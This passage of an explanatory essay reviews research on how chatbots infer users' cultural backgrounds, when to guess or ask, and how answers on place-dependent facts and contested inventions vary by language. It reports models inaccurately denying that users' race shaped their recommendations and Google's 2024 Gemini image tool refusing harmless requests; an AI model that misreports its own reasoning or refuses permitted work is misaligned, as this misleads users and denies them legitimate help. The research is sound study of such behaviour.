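Annotators who had lived in the countries played the part of the chatbot and gave the expected unit 91% of the time, so the cues were clear enough for people. The researchers then tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the user's question.

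With no cues, the models almost never named the right country. With one cue they named it around 80% of the time, and with two they were nearly perfect. Their answers to the users' questions improved much more slowly. Without cues, the answers used the right unit 30–60% of the time, since a model can often guess a plausible unit from the picture. With both cues, they were still right much less often than the country guesses. So a model might be able to tell that a user was French and still give a price in dollars.

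The models failed even though the prompt had already told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. They did better when told to work out the background first and then answer. With that instruction, the best model in each family that could reason step by step got the unit right at least as often as it had named the country. Letting the models reason without mentioning culture also helped, but less.

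Model size also mattered. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for cases where they inferred a background and then used it to choose the unit. Under the step-by-step instruction, the smallest Gemma model did this in 3% of conversations and the largest in 93%. All the models in the experiment were fairly small or built for speed, so the strongest models of late 2026 may have less trouble.

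The step-by-step instruction is an easy way for a developer to get prices in the right currency. It also makes the model rely more on its guess, which helps only when the guess is right and relevant.

On the questions about time and quantity, cues changed the models' answers, but often in the same direction for every country. In one set of clock images, the first cue changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model was responding more to the presence of a cue than to the culture it indicated.

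### The formula behind the two tasks

Miao and colleagues describe what an ideal model would do with an equation from probability theory:

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X), summed over every possible background B

The vertical bar means "given". Each part has a plain meaning:

- **X** is the conversation so far, and **y** is a possible answer, such as an oven temperature in Fahrenheit.
- **B** is a possible background. In CAPRI, this is simply a country.
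- **P(B | X)** is how likely the user is to have that background, given the conversation. Naming the user's country tests this part.
- **P(y | X, B)** is how likely the model should be to give that answer if the user does have that background.
- **Σ** means that the model multiplies these two numbers for each background and adds up the results.
- **P(y | X)** is the total, which is how likely the answer should be overall.

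Here is an example with invented numbers. A user asks how hot the oven should be, and the conversation suggests an 80% chance that the user is American. The model should answer in Fahrenheit 95% of the time for an American and 5% of the time for anyone else. Overall, it should answer this user in Fahrenheit 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05).

The models tested in CAPRI could estimate P(B | X) quite well but often answered as if they hadn't. They knew the user's country and the units used there, but didn't connect the two until the prompt linked them.

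The formula gives the probability of each answer, but a user receives only one, and the formula doesn't account for how bad a wrong answer would be. This matters a good deal for stories, because a child who asks for a story about her family's holiday and gets one about somebody else's can't correct it the way an American can convert a temperature from Celsius.

### How guesses go wrong

A model can guess wrong about users even when they have said who they are. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked three small open models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some users stated their age, gender, race or social class at the start, and others didn't. The topics were either neutral or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

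Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández also examined what the models had inferred about the user internally. One method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from the model's internal numbers. When the user had stated no identity, stereotypical topics led all three models to infer one, especially for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the inference contradicted what the user had said. For example, a model could internally represent a user as a woman if he asked about clothing design, even after he had said he was a man. The researchers could shift the model's representation back towards the stated identity by using the probe to adjust those internal numbers. This helps only users who have stated an identity, because the adjustment needs one as its target.

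Guesses can also affect advice without users knowing. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to chatbots from four companies, asking which American universities or neighbourhoods to consider. In some requests the user stated their race, in others they only hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning, for example, a volunteer organisation, and in the rest they gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up the racial make-up of each recommended place.

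Users who mentioned things that people associate with their race got recommendations for places with more people of that race, although they hadn't asked for this. Dialect had only a small and occasional effect on the choice of places, but it changed the descriptions. Hispanic users heard about "chef-friendly" neighbourhoods and Asian users about "foodie-friendly" ones.

When users asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models' answers were unreliable. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered that it hadn't, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 17.8% Black, compared with 11.3% when users had revealed no identity. When users had only hinted at their race, the models answered that they had considered it at most 7.7% of the time. These models are from 2024, and American racial categories aren't the same as cultures. But a parent who asks a model why the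 family in the story is Hindu may not get a true answer either.

Even deliberately stating an identity didn't guarantee a good result. When Black users asked one Llama model to take their race into account, it recommended the same few neighbourhoods to nearly all of them. Those neighbourhoods were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities in the test.

Different cues for the same group can also lead to different answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an outright statement. For each request, they measured how much the cue changed the answer compared with the same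 request without it, then calculated the correlation between the changes produced by different cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two patterns of change matched exactly.

| What Tonneau and colleagues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same group | 0.99 |
| Names and stated identity, same group | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same group | 0.70 |
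| Dialect and other cues, same group | 0.49 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |
| Different kinds of cue, same group | 0.66 |

In the last two rows, how users revealed their group affected the answers more than which group it was. This fits the clock images in CAPRI, where nearly any cue turned "evening" into "night". A developer who tests a story-writing model with names alone and finds no bias therefore can't conclude that users who reveal their background in other ways will fare equally well. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues, and less favourable answers with others.

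*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, reports results that are a little more reassuring. It compares six kinds of cue across seven models, using writing tasks as well as advice. Results were very similar across cues overall, but differed enough to change conclusions about bias.

### Real conversations contain fewer cues

Most of these experiments added the cues deliberately. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) instead used real conversations from two collections whose participants had described themselves to the researchers. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven facts about each user from a single conversation. Gender and English proficiency were the only facts on which the model beat a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. For religion, the model scored 58.8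 out of 100 and the baseline scored 59.9.

This is far from CAPRI's 80% after one cue. The tests differed, since Kimi didn't have to name a country, but the main reason for the gap is probably that few people mention Fnac and their phone number while chatting. CAPRI shows what a model can do with a clear cue but doesn't measure how often one turns up.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues also added questions about pay, law, health, benefits and politics to the conversations to see whether the answers depended on the user. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged only about $360. The recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the recommended salary, which was higher for people who had been chatting about luxury travel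 and lower for people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search.

Some topics come up more often in one group than in another, so a topic can act as a proxy for a group. Younger people, for example, talk more about looking for work, and so get slightly lower salary figures even if the model hasn't inferred their age. This makes the problem hard to fix with a prompt, because a model can't disregard an inference it hasn't made. The researchers told the models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, and this helped only with political questions.

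Something similar could happen with stories. If a parent has been asking about cheap flights, the model might write a bedtime story about a poorer family than it would for a parent who has been asking about wine. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only advice, but a developer could easily test it by asking for the same story after different conversations.

### When to guess and when to ask

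Whether a guess is good enough depends on what the model will use it for. Suppose a model is 80% sure which country a user lives in, and can use that guess to choose a temperature unit for a recipe or a religious holiday for a child's story. We can score how bad each outcome is, using invented numbers. Asking a short question scores 1, the wrong unit scores 2 because the user has to convert it, and the wrong holiday scores 20 because the child may feel that the story is for somebody else.

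If the model guesses the country correctly, the unit will be right too. The holiday is less certain, because people in one country follow different religions. Suppose 80% of people in the guessed country celebrate the holiday the model would choose. For simplicity, suppose also that the answer is wrong whenever the country is wrong, and that users always answer when asked a question.

| Invented example | Temperature unit | Holiday in a story |
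|---|---|---|
| Chance that the country is right | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the answer then suits the user | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of a wrong answer | 20% | 36% |
| Cost of a wrong answer | 2 | 20 |
| Expected cost of guessing | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Cost of asking | 1 | 1 |

The expected loss from guessing is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from a mistake. Guessing is better than asking for the unit but about seven times worse for the holiday, even though the model's confidence about the country is the same in both cases. Asking is better when the chance of being wrong is higher than the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake. That threshold is 50% for the unit but only 5% for the holiday, and a country alone will rarely give a model 95% confidence about someone's religion.

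Giving both units would be better still, since "180 °C (350 °F)" takes almost no extra effort to read. A story can't do that, but the model could write about one holiday and offer at the end to change it. A wrong guess would then matter less, at least for a parent who reads the story before bedtime. If the offer lowered the penalty for a wrong holiday from 20 to 5, the expected penalty for guessing would be 1.8, which is still higher than the penalty for asking.

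Different numbers can reverse the result. Some users would find a question about religion intrusive, and if that raised the penalty for asking from 1 to 8, guessing would be the better choice. A chatbot that asked three questions before every story would also lose users quickly.

Using average harm to decide when to ask also has a drawback, because the same people keep getting the wrong guesses. Any model that guesses by country will give a Christian family in a mostly Hindu city the wrong festival nearly every time, while their neighbours never notice that it is guessing. This is a reason to ask somewhat more often than the average alone would justify.

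### Privacy, mixed backgrounds and people abroad

Many people would object to a program working out their religion or ethnicity, even if it always guessed correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers check three conditions before allowing an inference: whether it does more good than harm, whether it breaks any privacy or discrimination law, and whether people would accept it if they knew about it. The last condition is difficult to meet when people can't tell that the program is making the inference.

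Memory features make it harder still, because an inference from one conversation can carry over into later ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, set up new ChatGPT accounts and expressed typical Republican or Democratic opinions without naming a party. In later sessions, ChatGPT's answers to other questions leaned towards the same politics. The study was small and covered only politics and one older version, GPT-4o.

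What ChatGPT stored was also hard to predict. When the researchers repeated their statements up to ten times, it saved nothing. After a longer discussion of abortion, it saved a paragraph about the user's views, and then saved the next opinion after the user stated it in one sentence. A user who once asked for a Passover recipe might have a similar note in memory and get stories about Jewish families for months without knowing why.

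Asking the user doesn't entirely remove the privacy problem, because the answer is also personal information. But the user at least knows what they have told the model and can decline to answer.

The formula handles mixed backgrounds poorly because it treats backgrounds as mutually exclusive, with probabilities that must add up to 100%. If a user has one Japanese parent and one Brazilian parent, the model may assign each background a probability of 50%, as if the user had only one of them and it was unclear which.

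*Don't Box Me In* (2026) describes a way around this. A model rates the plausibility of each country separately, from 0 to 1, so Japan and Brazil can both score highly. It also estimates the user's position on general cultural dimensions from 0 to 100, with 50 for "unclear / mixed". These scores describe mixed backgrounds better, but another of the paper's prompts has the model judge how naturally a dialogue fits a speaker from a given country. The model could easily rely on a stereotype and rate a quiet Brazilian as a poor fit for Brazil.

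People living abroad give cues that point to different countries. A Korean student in Lyon may have a Korean name, a French phone number and a habit of writing in English. CAPRI doesn't include such cases, because both cues in a conversation always point to the same country. The student needs prices in euros because she lives in France. She may want a story about Chuseok because she grew up in Korea, or she may be tired of people assuming that she does. A model that picks one country as her background and applies it to everything will get the prices or the story wrong.

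The human annotators in CAPRI had to have lived in the country they answered for, but most now live in the United States or Britain. Miao and colleagues first asked them where certain celebrities came from, to bring the earlier country to mind. Some annotators used the units of their current country regardless of the conversation, and the researchers discarded their answers. That was reasonable for the experiment, but the discarded answers show that people may not keep the habits of a country they once lived in.

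### Assuming nothing still favours someone

The usual reply to these objections is that a model that makes no guesses and has no information about the user falls back on its default perspective.

Kantharuban and colleagues have good evidence for this. When users gave no sign of their race, the recommendations contained no racial stereotypes, but they closely resembled those White users got after stating theirs. White users therefore lost nothing by leaving out their race, while other users had to reveal theirs, and risk being stereotyped, to get recommendations that fitted them as well.

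The models in CAPRI also had defaults. Given only the final question, they mostly declined to name a country, but when they named one it was usually the United States. Gemini gave every price in dollars. But for other measurements, the models preferred metric units, which Americans rarely use. So the defaults don't favour the same people on every question, and a developer has to check who benefits in each case.

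The privacy objection and the objection to defaults are both right, but they conflict only if the model needs information about the user's background, and for most stories it doesn't. Users can answer "Which holiday should the story be about?" without stating a religion, a nationality or where their parents came from. The Korean student can choose Chuseok or Bastille Day. The parent with two traditions can ask for both, and a Hindu family can ask for a Christmas story, though even a correct guess about their background would have led to a different holiday.

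## Deciding what may vary between readers and what must stay the same

A model that adapts its writing to readers needs a way to tell which parts of a text can change and which can't. For example, a user who asks for a story about Chuseok has chosen the festival, but the history of Korea should stay the same. Suppose teachers in several countries ask for a page that explains radio to twelve-year-olds. That page could contain five kinds of content.

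| Kind of content | Test | Example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with one answer | Would informed people everywhere give the same answer, whoever asked? | Radio waves travel at the speed of light | Only the wording |
| Facts that depend on place | Does naming a place settle the question? | FM stations use 76–95 MHz in Japan and 87.5–108 MHz in most other countries | The place |
| Contested attributions | Do documented claims still conflict after everyone has named their place? | Who invented radio | The amount of detail, but not the list of serious claimants |
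| Value judgements | Could two people agree on every fact and still disagree? | Whether a government should own radio stations | The view the model argues for, if the user asks for one |
| Illustrations and tone | Could the writer swap it without changing any claim? | A cricket commentary or a baseball commentary | Almost anything |

The tests apply to single sentences, because most topics mix several kinds of content. For example, insulin lowers blood sugar everywhere, but its price varies by country. People dispute who deserves credit for discovering it, and whether it should be free is a value judgement.

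A factual question can have a single correct answer that mentions differences between people. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that everyone should get the same explanation of a warranty or a company policy, but that medical guidance can depend on age or pregnancy because there is medical evidence that these matter. The medical rule is still the same for all readers, but what it recommends depends on the reader's age or whether they are pregnant.

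### Facts that depend on place

*XLQA* (2025), a set of 3,000 questions, separates those with the same answer everywhere from those whose answer changes by region. The researchers looked for regional questions by generating answers and flagging those that differed in meaning from the English original. Answers can also differ because of a mistake or a real dispute, so someone has to find out the reason before deciding that the answer should vary by region.

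A larger test shows which place models default to when a question doesn't name one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?", to 32 models in 12 languages. Annotators supplied the right answers for 49 countries and regions. In the 11 languages other than English, about half of the models' answers included the American one. Coincidence would account for about 26% of answers, since some countries share an answer with the United States (the drinking age is also 21 in Indonesia). The gap between the actual and coincidental rates ranged from roughly zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

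So the default for laws and phone numbers is American, even though the country models mention most often is Japan. These American answers vary in how much harm they do. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. A Korean who asks for a dialling code and gets the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan loses a few seconds. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid for the language and the model chose the one that matched the American answer, such as 911 for a question in Spanish, which is right in Mexico but not for a reader in Spain, who needs 112.

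Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with more people. Their Spanish answers, for example, tended to suit readers in Mexico, Spain and Argentina rather than Bolivia or El Salvador. Instruction tuning reduced this imbalance but increased the share of American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning models to be helpful leads them to list more answers, and that the extra answer is often American.

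The simple fix for a single sentence is to name the place in it. "Call 112" is true only for some readers, but adding "In Spain" makes it true for all of them, in any language. Naming the place in the question helps less reliably. The CAPRI experiments showed that models can recognise a user's country and still not use it. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when the more accurate models got a question about a named place wrong, they were especially likely to give the American answer.

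### Values differ between cultures, but truth doesn't

Surveys have repeatedly found that people in different cultures disagree about what is good. This doesn't mean that what is true also differs between cultures. In fact, the finding that they disagree relies on truth being the same everywhere. If Finns and Jordanians differ about the importance of God, that is true in both Helsinki and Amman.

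The two claims are easy to confuse when a text doesn't say which place it describes. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) presents MIND, a system that looks for conflicts between documents in different languages, including the English and Spanish documents behind a chatbot for new mothers. MIND generates yes-or-no questions from the English passages, finds related Spanish passages, answers each question from both, and has a language model classify any difference as a contradiction or a "cultural discrepancy". A person then reviews what MIND has flagged, which can catch a conflict before a chatbot passes it on.

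One of their cultural discrepancies concerns childbirth. In a passage about Afghanistan, most women give birth at home, usually with a grandmother's help. In another about Burma, most are encouraged to have Caesareans on a date the doctor sets. Both can be true, and adding the country names to the passages removes the conflict.

Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues use "cultural discrepancy" broadly, for differences in practices, policies and institutions as well as values. That is reasonable for a tool that only flags passages for review, but it would be risky as a rule for writing answers. For example, how much risk a woman should be free to accept in a home birth is a question about values, but whether the birth is more dangerous without a midwife is a medical question whose answer doesn't depend on what people in a country prefer.

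Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, draw a similar line between fact-based and value-based questions about social groups. One fact-based question is whether American law allows a synagogue to consider only Reform Jews for its executive director. One value-based question is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. They mark one answer to this second question as correct, but acknowledge that other people may prefer different values from theirs.

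It may help a model to decide whether a difference between groups matters before it answers a question. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models do this with the value-based questions, and the method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. A higher score means more agreement with the people who wrote the test on matters such as affirmative action. Supplying the right label in the first step didn't always improve the final answer. The researchers left out the fact-based questions on purpose, so it isn't clear whether the two steps would help a model separate facts from values.

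For value judgements, a model can describe the main positions the same way to everyone and argue for one when a user asks it to. The position it takes shouldn't depend on the language of the question, but it often does. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. When the countries in a dispute had different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers used. The researchers often asked which side was justified, which encourages a model to choose, but a user asking in Turkish about the Aegean islands may well phrase the question that way.

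Telling a model to be fair doesn't seem to be enough to make it fair. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models paired national accounts of 109 historical events and asked which was correct. On events between the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American account 81% of the time. When the researchers asked for an unbiased answer, it did so 83% of the time. When they told it to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. The test included only 14 such events and the models are old, but in this test, asking for a national perspective changed the answers much more than asking for an unbiased answer did.

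### Who invented radio, in twelve languages

Contested attributions are harder than the other kinds because the record supports several answers and a reader's location doesn't determine which is right. The most thorough test is by Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*. They selected 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants and wrote questions about them in 12 languages. In June 2026, they put each question to 11 models five times, with no other instructions, and obtained 75,896 usable responses. Two language models, neither of which coded its own answers, recorded which claimants each answer named and agreed 98.4% of the time.

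Only 4.6% of responses presented one claimant as settled fact and mentioned no rivals. Another 34.9% named a main claimant but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% left open who deserved the credit.

The 4.6% figure probably understates the rate in ordinary use, because more than four-fifths of the questions already named two claimants ("Was X invented by A or by B?"). When the question was just "Who invented X?", 11.2% of answers left out all rival claimants. People who have never heard of a dispute will usually ask the question this way.

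The rate also depended on the invention. It was 23.6% for insulin, where the models often left out Frederick Banting's Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu, 10% for the airplane and zero for calculus. Guey and colleagues link erasure to inventions whose dominant claimant is English-speaking. That fits most of the worst cases but not the periodic table, which had a rate of 9% and whose dominant claimant is the Russian Dmitri Mendeleev. Among the models, Grok 4.3 erased rivals most often (11.5%) and GLM-5.1 least often (0.7%).

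The language of the question affected which claimants the answers named. Guey and colleagues assigned each claimant the main language of the country that makes the claim, then compared how often the claimant was named in answers in that language and in answers in the other languages.

| Claimant | Language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
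| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Alexander Graham Bell (telephone) | English | 100% | 100% |
| Nicolae Paulescu (insulin) | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Peter Mansfield (MRI, the control) | English | 98% | 94% |

Overall, asking in a claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming that claimant by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). This estimate adjusts for the length of the answer, the form of the question, and how prominent and widely commemorated each claimant is. The odds are the chance that an answer names the claimant divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a claimant who appears in 60% of answers, the odds are 1.5, and multiplying them by 1.80 would raise the share to about 73%. The average rise was only 6.3 percentage points, partly because many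 claimants already appeared in nearly every answer. For the open questions alone, asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds by 3.01.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was the control. English is the language of all its main claimants, so no language should favour one nation's claimant over another's. English answers still named each of them 2 to 4 points more often. Guey and colleagues treat this as little or no effect, but it also shows that rates can move this much without any national rivalry. Meucci's 6-point gain is not much larger, while Popov's 37-point gain is far larger. Paulescu gained nothing in Romanian, so a claimant's own language doesn't always help.

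The cause is unclear. The effect was stronger for people whose countries commemorate them with holidays, banknotes or statues, but Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to the invention of printing who has no such commemoration, still gained 11 points in Korean. The size of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language didn't explain the effect either. Guey and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the wider body of writing in each language, which they couldn't measure.

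The study has other limits. Models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading Russian from that of writing it. No human coders checked the labels. Nine of the 12 languages are European, and the disputes are mostly Western, with only one involving a Chinese claimant. A reply can also name Popov without saying he was first.

### An answer about radio for every language

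Radio was one of the better topics in this study, since fewer than 1% of answers left out every rival claimant. Almost every reader learned that there was a dispute, but the claimants named varied by language. Nearly all answers mentioned Guglielmo Marconi, while about half of those not in Russian left out Popov. Jagadish Chandra Bose appeared in 36% of Hindi answers and 29% of answers in other languages.

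An answer that would hold in every language could read like this:

> No single person invented radio. Heinrich Hertz showed in the late 1880s that radio waves exist. In 1894 and 1895, Oliver Lodge in Britain, Jagadish Chandra Bose in India and Alexander Popov in Russia each demonstrated equipment that could detect them. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian working in Britain, applied for a patent in 1896 and built a successful business sending wireless messages. Nikola Tesla in the United States and Roberto Landell de Moura in Brazil also did important early work. Many countries call Marconi the inventor, while Russia celebrates Popov on Radio Day. Who counts as the inventor depends on whether you mean showing that radio could work or making it useful.

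Every sentence stays true in translation, and the sentence about national credit names the country. The order is roughly chronological, so translators don't have to decide which country's inventor comes first. A Russian version could add a paragraph about Popov's receiver, and a Brazilian version could add one about Landell de Moura, as long as neither removes anyone. A much shorter version for younger children could say that several people worked on radio, Marconi made a business of it, and Russians remember Popov.

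Stories have more freedom than explanations because a character can be wrong or one-sided. A teacher in a story set in St Petersburg may tell the class that Popov invented radio, as a real teacher there might. But if the narrator says it, or the story ends with a page of "true facts", the same standard applies as in an explanation.

Models probably know enough to name every serious claimant. When a question named a claimant, 84–91% of answers included that person. A developer could instruct a model to do this and then compare the names it gives in each language. Guey and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, since they gave the models only the questions.

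### Choosing facts is already a perspective

The draft about radio leaves out Édouard Branly, the French physicist whose detector several of the others built on. A French reader might well object that a list of true statements can still take a side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that every political topic forces a model to take some kind of position and that inaction can favour a side too, but it also recommends ways to approximate neutrality.

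It's true that no selection is neutral, but it doesn't follow that all selections are equally good, or that truth varies with the person selecting. One way to judge an omission is by whether the missing fact would change what the reader concludes. The draft leaves out Branly, but its readers still learn that radio had many inventors and no agreed first one. If it said only that Marconi invented radio, they would come away with a belief that the mention of Popov alone would have put in doubt.

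The objection has more force against a developer who writes one answer in English and translates it for everyone, because that spreads one country's selection to every language. A fairer method is to collect the claimants that appear in models' answers in each language, check the documents behind each claim, and give every reader the combined list. With this method, Branly would probably have appeared in the French answers, and the draft would have had to include him. Some claimants will still be left out for lack of space, but the writer can at least state the rule for the selection, such as "the people historians discuss most often".

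### An earlier test, and what "your country" means

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, had earlier asked whether a model's answer follows the language of the question or the country where the model comes from. They tested GPT-4 and four small models, one each from Korea, China, Japan and the United States. The first part of the test had 70 factual questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, such as "What is your country's name?" and "What is your country's international dialing code?"

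The culture reflected in the answers mostly followed the language of the question. When asked in English, the Chinese model Qwen gave the American answer 56% of the time and the Chinese answer 9% of the time, according to human judges. Kim and Kim call this "inference bias".

The answer to "your country's name" depends on who is asking and who is answering. A model has no country, as many of GPT-4's replies stated. If the question means the user's country, "Republic of Korea" is a sensible guess when the question is in Korean, and giving the same name in all four languages would be worse. Kim and Kim treat such questions as having one factual answer per country and test for consistency, but the questions measure which country a model assumes. That is worth knowing, and Mor-Lan and colleagues measured it more cleanly by having their question writers avoid phrases like "your country".

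The second part covered four disputes: the history of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, the Dokdo or Takeshima islets, the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, and the "comfort women" whom Japan's military forced into sexual slavery. The model's origin mattered more here. The Korean model's answers mostly favored Korea, whatever language the researchers used. The Chinese model's answers favored China less firmly, and the Japanese model's answers did not clearly favor Japan.

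The test was small, with four disputes and four question formats, and the format had a large effect on the answers. When the Korean model could answer freely, 12 of its 16 answers were neutral or unusable, but none were when it had to choose between two countries. Forcing a choice can reveal a leaning, but it can also create one in a model that would otherwise have described both positions.

The comfort women issue also shows why a writer should decide what may vary claim by claim rather than for a whole topic. The system's existence is a documented fact, and a model shouldn't present it as one of two national views. What Japan still owes the survivors is partly a legal question and partly a moral one, and an answer can set out the competing positions.

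### Consistent, accurate and suited to the reader

*Cross-lingual consistency* is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) distinguish this from accuracy and from fit to the user. A model could score 60% in both English and Spanish but be inconsistent because it gets different questions right in each. It could also be perfectly consistent while giving the same wrong answer in both. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language would be consistent too, but it would ignore what she has said about herself.

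A developer needs different measures for different content. For a fact with one answer, it is enough to measure accuracy in every language, because accurate answers will also be consistent. For a fact that depends on place, answers should agree across languages once the user has named the place, but often shouldn't before that. For a contested attribution, answers in every language should list the same claimants. Illustrative examples don't need to match, so one answer can use cricket and another baseball.

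Resck and colleagues are concerned with users who have stated a background. In their example, a British user asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. Their training method, C-3PO, uses direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same multiple-choice question about everyday life in eight languages.
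2. The answer that most languages share becomes the preferred one, provided at least two languages chose it and there is no tie.
3. In a language that disagreed, the model's own answer becomes the rejected one. In a language that agreed or gave an invalid answer, the rejected answer is a random alternative.
4. The model trains on all eight versions of the question together, after the researchers have thinned out the data so that the languages that usually win don't dominate.

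The method doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is correct. This is useful for questions that have no correct answer, but it means that the method trains only for agreement. Resck and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for a small Qwen model, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2 27B. Simply telling the models the user's nationality gave averages of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62.

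Training also made Llama worse in some ways. Its answers matched the user's stated country 43% of the time, down from 50%, and its score on a test of cultural knowledge fell from 70% to 62% for the countries in the training data. A softer version of the method recovered most of this loss. The other two models changed much less. All three are small by current standards, and the test set came from only 79 basic questions.

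Consistency also rose when nobody had stated a nationality, which isn't clearly an improvement. A Korean and a Greek who each ask in their own language what people eat for breakfast should probably get different answers. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate here. They recommend consistency training only where the user's background is explicit, and warn that someone could use the same technique to impose one culture's answers on every language.

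The method would also need to change for contested attributions. If a model answered "Marconi" in eleven languages and "Popov" in Russian, training on the most common answer would teach it to drop Popov from its Russian answers, making the model more consistent but less informative. A better target would be the combined list of documented claimants, which a single multiple-choice option can't express.

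Changing the prompt may be enough for some purposes. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Asking it to take the perspective of someone from the relevant group worked best overall, ahead of adjusting its internal activations or training it further. This suggests that the model already contained the other answers and was selecting among them. But matching the Bulgarian answers is a different goal from finding one answer that serves everybody, since the Bulgarian answers may have omissions of their own.

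### When inclusion overrides fact

A model can also go wrong by varying something that should stay fixed. In the best-known case, from February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google stopped the app from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature.

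Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for a football player or someone walking a dog. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

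Of the five kinds of content, Google had applied a rule for illustrations to facts. The ethnicity of a dog walker is a free choice, and always choosing the same one would leave people out, but a picture of German soldiers in 1943 is a claim about the past. Accuracy can also require variety. More than two million Indians served in the Second World War, so a history of the Allied armies that showed only white soldiers would be inaccurate as well as exclusionary.

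Wang and colleagues see the episode as one example of models' wider failure to tell fair differentiation from prejudice. They also report that Claude gave the military fitness requirements for men and women as identical, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. The fitness requirements in a given country and year are a matter of fact, while casting a film involves a value judgement. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing bias can make a model worse at recognising real differences, so a general instruction to avoid bias may cause errors like these.

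Google's image feature of 2024 isn't evidence about current models, and the US "truth-seeking" principle has since explicitly required historical accuracy in models that federal agencies buy. But a model could still make the same mistake in text. A developer who tells a model to vary its characters' backgrounds should apply that instruction only when the story's setting leaves those backgrounds open or the user has asked for an invented past. A fantasy about Black Vikings is fine as long as the model doesn't present it to a child as history.

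## Explaining a subject to readers from different cultures

A writer can adapt an explanation to readers' cultures by choosing examples that are easier for them to follow, or by adding what people in different cultures have thought about the subject. In a page on eclipses for twelve-year-olds, a cricket ball may work better than a baseball as a model of the Moon for a child in Lahore, but using one doesn't change the page's content. Telling the child that in Hindu stories the demon Rahu swallows the Sun does add content. A writer can do either without the other, and each can go wrong in different ways.

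### Changing the examples

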